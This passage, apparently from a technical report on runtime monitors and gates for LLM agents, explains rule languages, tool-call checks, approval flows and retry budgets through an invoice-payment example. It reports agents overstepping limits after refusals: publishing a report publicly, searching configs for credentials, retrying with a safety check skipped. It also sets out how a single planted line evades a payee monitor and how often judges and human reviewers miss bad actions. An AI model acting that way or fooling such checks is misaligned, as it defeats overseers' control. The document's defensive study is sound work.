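The payment is allowed if the approval came 12 hours ago but not if it came 48 hours ago, although the two payment calls are identical. Kekatos and colleagues ran such rules through MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic, and got the expected verdicts. They had to write the test logs themselves because the public recordings of agents contain no timestamps.

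"Eventually" is useful for stating duties, such as entering every payment in the ledger. These duties are not safety properties, and which rules a gate can enforce is a separate question.

### AgentSpec's triggers, checks and responses

Few people who operate agents will want to write formulas. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, offer a small rule language with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check, and a response. A rule for the invoice system, modelled on their example of a bank transfer, might be:

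```
rule @inspect_payment
trigger
    send_money
check
    !is_confirmed_account
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so this rule makes the agent pause and ask the user before paying an unconfirmed account. Other rules can stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model reconsider. A rule with several conditions takes effect only when all of them hold.

The rule is easy to read because the difficult part is in `is_confirmed_account`, a Python function. The function can search the earlier run, but the rule language has no operator for "once" or "within 24 hours", so each author has to program that search by hand.

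Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a robot or drive a car. With the rules on, the robot agent completed no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The driving software passed all eight traffic scenarios. Checking the rules' conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

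According to the paper's abstract, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions. But the agent tried to run code in 422 of 750 risky tasks, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. The researchers also judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks used in the test, so the results are better evidence that the language can express such rules than that the rules would catch an unfamiliar risk.

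### VIGIL's rules across several calls

A run can break a rule even when each call in it looks acceptable on its own. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes a run in which an agent estimated a camera's motion, used the estimate to detect moving objects in a driving video, and validated the final output. The rules also required the agent to validate the motion estimate before using it, but it never did.

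VIGIL is a monitor for agent skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions, scripts and tool interfaces. Skills often come with rules in ordinary language, and nothing enforces them. VIGIL expresses them in six forms:

| Form | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| Absence | The reading agent never sends an email |
| Precedence | The payments agent pays an account only after checking it |
| Response | A ledger entry follows every payment |
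| Bounded response | The ledger entry comes within the next five recorded events |
| Resolution | An error in a draft payment list is gone from the last draft |
| Until | After a supplier announces a new bank, it receives no payments until staff confirm the change |

A rule can link its events with a shared variable. In the precedence example, the agent can pay only an account it has checked, so checking account 2291 does not permit a payment to account 7740.

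Rules in these forms are easy to check because the recorded run is finite. "The agent checked this account earlier" becomes a list of alternatives: the check was event 1, or event 2, and so on up to the present. VIGIL passes the list and the recorded facts to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the facts contradict the rule, the solver's output identifies the event responsible, and the software that runs the tools can block the call.

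On 152 labeled runs, Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, Progent (which restricts each tool call through an allow-list) and a judge that read each run in full.

| System | Violations caught, out of 72 | Compliant runs flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Judge (Claude Opus 4.6) | 48 | 5 |

The comparison somewhat favours VIGIL because the researchers kept only violations they could identify in the trace, and they approximated rules that the other languages could not express. On AgentDojo, where one call often reveals the problem, VIGIL has almost no advantage over the judge. It caught 298 violations and the judge caught 297, with about the same number of false alarms. VIGIL's added complexity seems worthwhile mainly for rules that link several steps.

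VIGIL treats anything missing from the trace as something that did not happen, so it depends on complete records. It missed one violation in which an agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The rules required an integrity check between those two steps, but the trace contained only the call to the script, not the steps inside it.

### Contracts that separate the agent's duties from its surroundings

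A payments agent can follow its rule and still pay the wrong account. This happens if the rule is to pay the account on file and a member of staff has mistyped that account as 7740. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, separate such failures from those where the agent breaks its rule. Each of their contracts has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. For the payments agent, the assumption could be that every account on file carries a confirmation from staff, and the guarantee could be that the agent pays only accounts on file. If an entry has no confirmation, the monitor reports a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

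The assumption still has to be something the monitor can test. It could check that the entry has a confirmation mark, but not that the staff member typed the right number.

ContrAgent turns each contract into a finite-state machine that may change state after each action. A contract stays active while a duty is open. For instance, if the agent has paid but not yet updated the ledger, the contract fails only if the session ends without the entry. The same machine can gate a live agent's actions or evaluate a recording. No AI model takes part in the check, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. ContrAgent also searches its library for conflicting contracts, which matters when several departments write rules for one agent. According to the paper's abstract, ContrAgent was competitive with judges and other guardrails on four benchmarks, with far less delay. Agent-C, a related system,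 checks temporal constraints while the model generates its output.

### Why one logic may not be enough

Ferrando (2026) argues in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* against building a system around a single logic. His software, AgenticRV, sends each monitor only the events and fields it needs, translates the monitors' verdicts into a common set such as "permit" and "reject", and then applies one policy to the translated verdicts.

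His main experiment involves an agent that handles computer incidents. A temporal monitor permits repairs only after a recent approval and a recent backup point. A second monitor, written in ordinary code, checks the destination and text of outgoing reports. In seven scripted runs with six unsafe and 28 safe requests, each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they stopped all six and blocked no safe requests. The script included problems for each monitor to catch, so the experiment shows that the two can work together, but not how often an operator would need both.

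The paper's condition on what a monitor must receive applies to every rule language. Let τ and τ′ be any two histories that could occur, obs(τ) the part of a history that reaches the monitor, and b(τ) the correct answer. The monitor can always be right only if

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′).

If two histories give the monitor the same input but require different verdicts, the monitor will get at least one wrong, whatever logic its rules use. When Ferrando removed the incident number from the temporal monitor's input, an approval for incident A permitted a report about incident B. In the invoice system, an approval without an invoice number would have the same effect.

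Filtering can also distort a rule about recency. If the rule defines "recent" as "within the last six events", and a filter drops routine events before they reach the monitor, the monitor may treat an old approval as recent. Anyone who changes what a monitor receives therefore has to check its rules again.

Whoever writes a rule also has to decide whether the rule covers attempts or only completed actions. The rule "The agent never requests an unapproved payment" is permanently broken by the first such request, even if a gate blocks it. A gate that enforces this rule literally would refuse everything afterwards. The rule "No unapproved payment goes through" still holds when the gate blocks the request, so the agent can make a valid payment later.

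### How well models translate written policy

Most companies have far more written policy than their staff can turn into formal rules, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, a description of each agent and three sample rules. For the code and robot agents, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested the resulting rules on the rest.

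The model's rules flagged 87% of the risky code. They passed five of the eight driving scenarios, while rules written by people passed all eight. The robot result is hard to interpret because the paper uses 95.56% both for the share of risky cases that the rules stopped and for precision, which normally means the share of stopped cases that were risky. The paper also reports 70.96% for recall, which normally means the share of risky cases caught. The rules may therefore have missed about 4% of the hazards or about 29%.

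Some of the generated rules were too narrow. One covered only the sensitive files that appeared in the examples, and another applied a speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane. Others were too broad. One meant to prevent dangerous pouring banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant.

VIGIL uses a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to draft the rules. The model may use only actions and values that occur in the run, and ordinary code rejects any draft that uses others. This check catches references to tools that don't exist, but not well-formed rules with the wrong meaning. For example, one skill restricted bulk calendar changes, but the model left "bulk" out of the rule, so the monitor flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. Li and colleagues attribute VIGIL's false alarms to translation errors like this one. They did not score the translations separately, so the 69 catches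 and 8 false alarms measure the drafting and the checking together.

Translation also accounts for 4.05 of the 4.38 seconds in an average VIGIL run. A company could save this time by storing the rules for each skill, and someone could then review them before they take effect.

A faithful translation of instructions also reproduces any gaps in them. Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills. It flagged 44, and they confirmed violations in 34 of those. In a bundle from Databricks, one skill requires the agent to stop if a certain command-line tool is missing or out of date, but other skills give commands for the same tool without mentioning this, and the agent carried on without a valid version check. In one NVIDIA workflow, the agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors because the instructions set no limit on retries, and a perfect translation would have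 set none either. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

### Five generic rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how far a few reusable rules can go, without running an agent. They took recorded runs from existing benchmarks, converted each tool call into an event of a certain type, and passed the events to a monitor. Their five generic rules require an earlier approval for any action that

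- deletes or cancels something,
- turns off a protection,
- moves money,
- sends data out, or
- changes a device or setting.

On STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful step in 347 of 483 attack chains (71.8%). Three existing monitors agreed on exactly these 347, which is good evidence that the software applied the rules correctly, but not that the rules are good. On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22% to 38%).

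Temporal logic contributed little to these results. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so the condition "no earlier approval" always holds and every risky type of action triggers a rule. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. In banking, where ordinary tasks also move money, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of benign runs. Given these rates, the researchers consider the generic rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

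In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, which would give a gate time to act. Some of these early warnings may be coincidences, though, because the rules often fire on legitimate actions, and a run under attack usually includes some of those.

The conversion into events can also go wrong. The researchers' software recognised approvals by looking for strings in tool names, including "ack" for "acknowledge". That string also appears in "Slack", so inviting a user to Slack counted as an approval and stopped the rules from firing for the rest of the run. After the researchers fixed this and a related error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1% and benign firing fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. Other reasonable ways of sorting the tools gave detection rates between 69% and 80% and benign firing rates between 26% and 44%. A company that writes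 its own rules can avoid most of this uncertainty by assigning each tool to a type by hand.

Rules about types of action are weakest when the harm is in the content. On R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records that includes privacy leaks, misinformation and unsafe advice, the five rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones.

### What the payee rule adds

The banking runs contain the earlier data that the payee rule needs. A payee counts as known if its account number appeared earlier in a recipient or sender field. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a similar rule for email in AgentDojo's office tasks, where the recipient must have appeared in an earlier tool result, for example as a contact or a meeting participant.

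| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Office: sending data out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

In banking, looking at earlier data cuts the false alarm rate from 44% to 24% and lowers the detection rate by about nine percentage points. That is a good trade for such a simple rule, but the benign samples are very small. The 95% confidence interval for the 24% rate runs from 11.5% to 43.4% and overlaps with the interval for the 44% rate.

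Across 700 pooled benign banking runs, the payee rule cleared 75 that the generic rule had flagged, which is firmer evidence that the reduction is real. The payee rule could not flag any new runs, because it can fire only where the generic rule does. The runs repeat the same 25 tasks with different models and defences, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of banking work.

No agent ran in this study, so the percentages measure how often a rule would have fired, not what an agent would have done next. A live agent might respond to a block by asking the user or by finding another way to get the same result.

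### One planted line

The payee rule relies on the trace, and an attacker can write into parts of it. To test this, Kekatos and colleagues added one line with the attacker's account number or address to each attacked run that the two rules had flagged, then reran the monitor. When the line looked like a directory entry, or like a quoted or forwarded message containing one, the monitor accepted the attacker as known in 379 of 403 banking runs (94%) and 201 of 203 office runs (99%). It never did so when the number appeared in an ordinary sentence or in a different format.

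An honest mistake could have the same effect. If the old thread in Marlow's email contained a line like "Recipient:" followed by the number ending in 7740, the monitor would list 7740 as known, and the payee rule would allow the payment it is meant to stop.

Accepting only tool results doesn't solve the problem, because the planted line can imitate one. The office rule already had this restriction and still failed in 99% of the runs. In the stricter version, a payee becomes known only if its number arrives in the response to a lookup that the agent issued. A planted line isn't a response to any lookup, so it has no effect. This change reduced the evasion rates from 94% and 99% to zero, and the rules flagged the same number of attacks and benign runs as before.

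On runs without a planted line, the simple and strict versions give identical results, so an ordinary test would not have revealed that the simple one was unsafe. The strict version has been tested only against this one family of attacks, and its designers acknowledge that it fails if an attacker can forge a lookup or corrupt the tool that answers it. An easier attack also seems possible, because the rule counts senders as known. A fraudster could transfer one cent to the company and then appear in a genuine list of transactions.

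The strict version would not have prevented Marlow's July losses either, because a real lookup in the supplier file would have returned 7740. Kekatos and colleagues propose further conditions that would help. A trusted contact must predate the session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee needs explicit confirmation. They could not test them because the recordings lack the necessary information.

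### What a trace must record

Kekatos and colleagues therefore propose twelve fields for every event. The table shows what the invoice system might record for a correct payment of Marlow's June invoice.

| Field | Example entry | What a rule can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 3 June, 14:05 | Requiring an approval from the last 24 hours |
| `actor` | Payments agent | Limiting which agent may pay |
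| `tool` | `send_money` | Recognising the call |
| `action` | Payment | Covering all tools that move money |
| `object` | Marlow's June invoice | Preventing a second payment of the same invoice |
| `recipient` | Account ending in 2291 | Comparing the payee with earlier data |
| `source` | Lookup in the supplier file | Tracing the account number to its origin |
| `approval_id` | The manager's approval of this invoice | Tying the approval to one payee and amount |
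| `session_id` | The June payment run | Telling old contacts from new ones |
| `state_before` | Invoice open | Refusing to pay a settled invoice |
| `state_after` | Invoice settled | Confirming that the payment had the intended effect |
| `trust_domain` | Records that only staff can edit | Excluding values that come from emails |

According to the researchers, the software that runs the tools has all this information when it makes the call, so recording it adds little overhead. AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge record the tools and actions, and some of the objects and recipients. They contain no real times, session numbers, states or trust domains, and hardly any approvals.

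An approval field is useless if nobody has a chance to approve anything. Each AgentDojo run has one user message, at the start, so the user never sees a proposed action. In STAC, only 3 of 483 runs contain an approval before the harmful step. Tau-bench's policy requires the agent to ask before it changes anything. Its runs average about seven user messages, and in 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%) the user gives permission before a change. But Tau-bench has no attacks, so it can't show how many an approval rule would stop.

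The invoice system has the same gap as AgentDojo. Its planning agent overwrites the supplier file and orders the payment without pausing. So `approval_id` would stay empty on every payment until the company adds a step where the agent proposes the new account and waits for a person to answer.

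## Checking each action before it runs and handling a refusal

A company with a rule against paying unconfirmed accounts needs software that applies the rule before the bank receives a payment order. If the software refuses a payment, the invoice is still unpaid and the model will choose another step, so the builder also has to decide what happens next.

### Four places for a check

A payment passes through four layers. The model writes a tool call, the software around the model sends the call to a tool, the tool changes a record or contacts the bank, and the operating system opens the files and connections the tool needs. The system can check the payment at any of these layers.

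| Place | What the check can see | What can bypass it | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| During generation | The call as the model writes it, the trace, and records the check may query | Scripts whose steps are not tool calls; agents that run without the check | 44% more time per task in one test |
| At the tool call | The finished call, the trace, and records the check may query | Scripts whose steps are not tool calls | Milliseconds for ordinary code; an extra model call for a judge |
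| Inside the tool | The exact values and the current record, whichever agent makes the call | A second tool or a password that reaches the same record | Usually one extra lookup |
| In the operating system | Files and connections that the agent's programs open, including those its scripts open | Harmful content in a permitted operation; trusted programs outside the sandbox | From almost nothing to much slower file access |

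Checks lower in the table cover more routes but have less information about what an action means. The operating system can detect a connection to the bank but cannot identify which invoice the payment settles. A check at the tool call has the invoice number and the manager's approval, but it can miss what a script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine even though the script can contain any code.

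Putting the check inside the tool also lets the tool compare the account with the supplier file and send the payment as one indivisible step, so no other agent can edit the file in between.

In the invoice system, the rule on confirmed accounts therefore belongs in the payment tool, which every agent must use to pay. The rule that a manager must have approved the invoice within 24 hours belongs at the tool call, because checking it requires the trace. The operating system should block all other routes to the bank.

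### Agent-C, a check during generation

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced, checks a call before the model has finished its turn. A rule for the invoice system, modelled on one of theirs for shop orders, might be:

```
before(
    send_money(account=a), True,
    f:get_supplier_account(supplier=.*),
    output(f) == a && state(is_confirmed(a)) == true
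)
```

Before the agent pays account `a`, it must have looked up a supplier and received `a` as the result, and the supplier file must currently mark `a` as confirmed. If the model starts to write a payment to the account ending in 7740, Agent-C proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes the tool's name and then the arguments one by one. Agent-C checks each argument's type, and if one is wrong it discards only that argument.
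2. When the call is complete, Agent-C queries the tools' records through read-only functions. Here it asks whether 7740 is confirmed.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, like the one in VIGIL, then determines whether the run could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule.
4. If so, the software runs the call. If not, Agent-C returns to the start of the call and samples another, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely.
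5. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C gives the model an error message instead of running a call.

A rule that a ledger entry must follow every payment does not block the payment, because the solver checks whether some continuation could still satisfy the rule. Agent-C applies the rule when the model tries to finish. If the entry is missing, the run ends with an error status, but Agent-C cannot make the model write it.

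Going back to the middle of a call requires the model's probabilities for each next word or word fragment, which commercial providers do not fully expose. With commercial models, Agent-C therefore waits for the whole call and prompts the model again if the call breaks a rule. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With repeat prompting, the model completed 36.5% of the retail tasks, compared with 42.1% when Agent-C could go back to the middle of a call, and it used about 1.7 times as many output tokens.

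Kamath and colleagues report that conformance on tau-bench rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both 2025 models. These figures are consistent with pooling 165 ordinary customer requests and 34 in which the user tries to obtain something the policy forbids. The table covers only the ordinary requests. A task counts as successful only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule.

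| Model and setting | Conformance without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The 100% means that no run broke the rules as written. The researchers translated the benchmark's policy into rules, enforced them and measured conformance on the finished traces, so a policy requirement left out of the rules could not lower the score. The policy also requires the user to confirm certain changes, and the researchers made this checkable by adding a tool that records the confirmation in the trace. An agent that called the tool without asking the user would apparently satisfy the rule but not the policy. More than half of the airline tasks failed despite perfect conformance.

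Checking each action adds considerable time. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without it. The same tasks averaged 409 seconds with AgentSpec's rules and 494 with DynaGuard, a judge model.

### Gates that read the database

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a much simpler check at the tool call. Each check, or gate, is a short function that reads the proposed call and the current database, then returns "allow" or "reject" with a reason, without using a model or changing anything.

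The experiments used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to tau-bench. The benchmark's cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even when the airline's policy forbids it. The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In 78% of its failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error, so an operator reading the trace would have found no sign of trouble.

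Four gates raised the success rate over 250 runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). The gain was 12.3 points in 750 new runs per condition. The new runs used the same 50 tasks, so they rule out a lucky set of runs but do not show that the gates would work on other tasks. The agent also became more consistent, as the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts rose from 8% without gates to 26% with them.

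To audit the gates, the researchers counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the refused change.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Only eligible bookings may be cancelled | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| The agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| The number of passengers may not change | 9 | 9 (100%) |

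Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate, the only one whose removal lowered success. However, success fell by only 2 points, in a set that also contained a fifth gate, so the attribution seems less secure than the gate's perfect record would suggest. Removing the baggage gate raised success by 3 points. Because a gate in ordinary code gives the same answer every time, it can repeat the same mistake.

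The cancellation gate was most useful in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with the gate handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without it did so in at most one of 16. The gate reads the booking's record, so a convincing lie doesn't change its decision.

Gates did not help where the tools already enforced the policy. In τ²-bench's retail setting, a forbidden cancellation returns an error and changes no data. Adding gates there lowered the number of successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a bug made them reject corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. Gates seemed to help GPT-5.2, a stronger model that OpenAI has also since replaced. Its success rate in the airline setting rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not replicate that result, and the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 percentage points.

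### Responses to a violation

After a check finds a violation, the system can respond in several ways.

| Response | If the payments agent tries to pay 7740 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse with a reason | The agent learns that 7740 is unconfirmed | It looks for a way around the rule |
| Substitute another action | The tool pays 2291, the account on file | Marlow may really have changed banks |
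| Ask a person | An employee phones Marlow | The employee approves without phoning |
| Undo | Staff restore the old supplier file | Money already sent does not come back |
| Stop the run | The agent leaves the invoice for staff | Other invoices wait too |

Giving the model a reason for a refusal helps it choose a better next step. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of their gain may come from the gates' messages rather than from the blocks. Replacing a refused action with another is safest when the replacement does little harm if it is wrong, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it.

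Claude Code combines several of these responses in its auto mode, in which a model decides whether to allow actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the decision, and the tool results because they may contain prompt injections. A fast first stage clears most actions, and a slower second stage reviews those it flags.

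When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

The two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, a run with 200 harmless actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false block, so stopping at the first refusal would end many good runs early. The judge also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had consented to.

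### When the check itself fails

A gate can crash, time out or lose its connection to the supplier file. It fails open if it then lets the call through and fails closed if it refuses the call.

Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open. When one crashes, the software logs the error and runs the call anyway, so that a bug in a gate can't block valid calls. This is reasonable for a benchmark but dangerous for payments, because an attacker who found an invoice number that crashed the gate could get any payment through.

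Agent-C fails closed, because it runs a call only when the solver confirms the call is acceptable. An outage can therefore stop all work. If the supplier file is unavailable for an hour, the company pays nobody during that time, and the agents may keep retrying.

Asking a person to decide can bring more forbidden actions under review, but it also adds interruptions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a prototype in which a model sorts tools into categories such as spending or deleting, and the user's rules apply to each category. If the model fails or reports low confidence, the user decides. In a simulation of rules that forbid a category, asking the user lowered the share of forbidden tools that could run without review from 14% to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. It did not help with tools that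 the model misclassified confidently.

When the gate can't parse a file, the fault may lie in the gate or in the work it checks. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) assigns the fault according to who may write to the file. If the agent may, the failure counts against the agent's work. Otherwise, it counts against the checker. By this test, the gate should simply refuse a payment order that it can't parse, but if it can't parse the supplier file, which only staff may edit, the system should pause payments and alert staff.

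### How carefully people review requests

Asking a person to approve an action is useful only if the person reads the request, and survey evidence suggests that many don't. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The real figures are probably worse, since people tend to describe themselves favourably.

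Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people refuse dangerous commands. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

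Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and this experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had nothing to lose in a test environment. Claude Code's real users still approve 97% of requests, though most of those are presumably harmless.

Yan found more careful behaviour among people outside the software industry. In a simulated day, an assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven. They averaged 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

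Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, the session was short, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused. An employee who approves supplier payments is more like Anthropic's testers, with one bad request among dozens of good ones. Yan's figure also measures care imperfectly, because some participants may have wanted the extra actions. For instance, 88% of those who approved every action allowed an unrequested call to the airport.

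A third of Yan's participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among participants who had to approve every action. The groups are not perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited some participants only for the group with rules. Still, an "ask" rule seems to offer much less protection than its author might expect.

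Poorly designed approval requests make careful review harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports it analyses. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do to their files. A request to approve `send_money` that shows only an account number and an amount has the same fault. A more useful request would show that Marlow's confirmed account ends in 2291, the proposed one ends in 7740, and the new number came from an email.

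Asking users for approval less often, and about larger decisions, also helps. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those plan rejections will be about quality rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. Salerno and colleagues add that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

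### Undoing an action

People worry less about an action they can reverse. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who relies on backups and version control (software that keeps every earlier version of a file) to recover from an agent's mistakes. For a similar reason, Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the judge.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state that the system can return to. If the company had saved the supplier file before the June run, staff could have restored 2291 in seconds. But a checkpoint covers only what the company controls. Restoring the file would not bring back the €18,400 or recall an email that has reached a supplier.

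Restoring too much can also cause errors. Suppose the payments agent pays an invoice and then crashes, and the system returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent has no record of having paid, so it pays again. A common remedy is to give every payment order a unique number and have the bank refuse any order whose number it has already processed.

For actions outside a checkpoint's reach, the company needs a compensating action, meaning a new action that offsets the earlier one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed the idea for databases in 1987. They split a long transaction into steps and paired each step with another that offsets it, and after a failure the system runs the offsetting steps in reverse order. For Marlow's June invoice, these would be:

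1. Add a ledger entry that cancels the settlement.
2. Ask the company that received the money to return it.
3. Restore 2291 in the supplier file.

The second step may fail, because the other company can refuse or may have already spent the money. No compensating action can make a secret private again once somebody has read it.

The company can rely less on such repairs by changing the order and timing of actions. The agents should complete every check and every reversible step before making the payment. If the company also holds approved payments until the evening, it can still cancel a payment when someone notices a mistake in the afternoon. This delay is acceptable for invoices due at the end of the month, but it would not suit an agent that has to act within seconds.

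### Retries that start a new cascade

A refused agent still has an unfinished task, and its next attempt may be worse than the one the gate blocked. In cases from Anthropic's internal use, an agent whose upload to an internal drive failed tried to publish the same report on a public site. Another agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A third failed a safety check before releasing software and retried with an option that skipped the check.

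In the invoice system, a gate might refuse a payment and report to the planning agent that 7740 is not in the supplier file. If the agent can edit the file, it may add the number and order the payment again, and the gate will allow it. The refusal would then have led the agent to corrupt the file that later payments depend on.

Retries can also multiply. If a planning agent submits an order three times, the payments agent tries each order three times, and the bank software repeats each call three times, one refused payment produces 27 calls. Some agents also repeat themselves. On one airline task in Reddy and colleagues' study, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five runs.

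When a judge checks the actions, each retry also raises the chance that it will miss a bad one. If a judge missed 17% of bad actions and the attempts were independent, at least one of three would get through 43% of the time. Similar attempts are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower. A circuit breaker can stop retries that are already under way, and a budget set in advance limits how many can occur.

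*Bounded Loops* develops such budgets. A bounded loop consists of a worker (here an agent), a gate that the worker cannot edit, and a limit on attempts. Only the gate can mark a step as done, even if the worker says it has finished. Several loops can form a workflow in which a late failure sends the work back to an earlier step. For instance, if a payment fails, the reading agent may have to read the invoice again.

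Sending work back is risky because it restores the attempts that the earlier steps had already used. If each step also had its own allowance of repairs, two steps could keep restoring each other's budgets and never stop. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore give the whole workflow a single repair budget R. If step v may make m_v attempts, the total number of attempts is at most

(R + 1) · Σ m_v,

where the sum runs over all steps. With four agents, three attempts each and two repairs, the limit is 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. The company can work this out before it starts the run.

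The spending limit applies during an attempt as well as between attempts, since one long attempt could otherwise spend several times the budget before the next check. Part of the budget stays in reserve so that a run that has to stop can still write a note on what it finished and what remains. An agent that kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors, as the one in NVIDIA's workflow did, would reach the limit, stop and leave a record for staff.

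Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their system's gates and found 47 in their own published catalogue that wrongly accepted work. Some accepted work even when the thing they were meant to check was missing, so an agent could succeed by deleting it. After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results, but they accepted 23.3% when the researchers introduced new kinds of damage. The researchers also found six limits that their system declared but never enforced. They did not compare their system with any other.

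Even when it works, a budget of this kind limits attempts and computing costs but doesn't limit the harm that one accepted action can do. A single attempt sent €18,400 to the wrong account, so the payment tool needs its own daily limit on how much money it can send.

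## What a runtime check can and cannot guarantee

A gate in the payment tool can guarantee that a daily limit holds, provided that every payment passes through it and its running total is correct. It can't guarantee that the company ever pays a particular bill, because it can only block payments, not make them. For several kinds of monitor, computer scientists have worked out exactly what can be guaranteed, assuming the monitor has reliable facts. When those facts come from a judge, such as a language model, the most anyone can promise is an error rate, and only under conditions that agents often violate.

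### Monitors that can only stop a run

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and end the run just before a step that would break a rule. Such a monitor has information only about the current run, so each run must satisfy or break the rule by itself. The monitor also can't know what later steps will do, so it can't let a run break the rule temporarily and rely on later steps to repair it. And it has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, so these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

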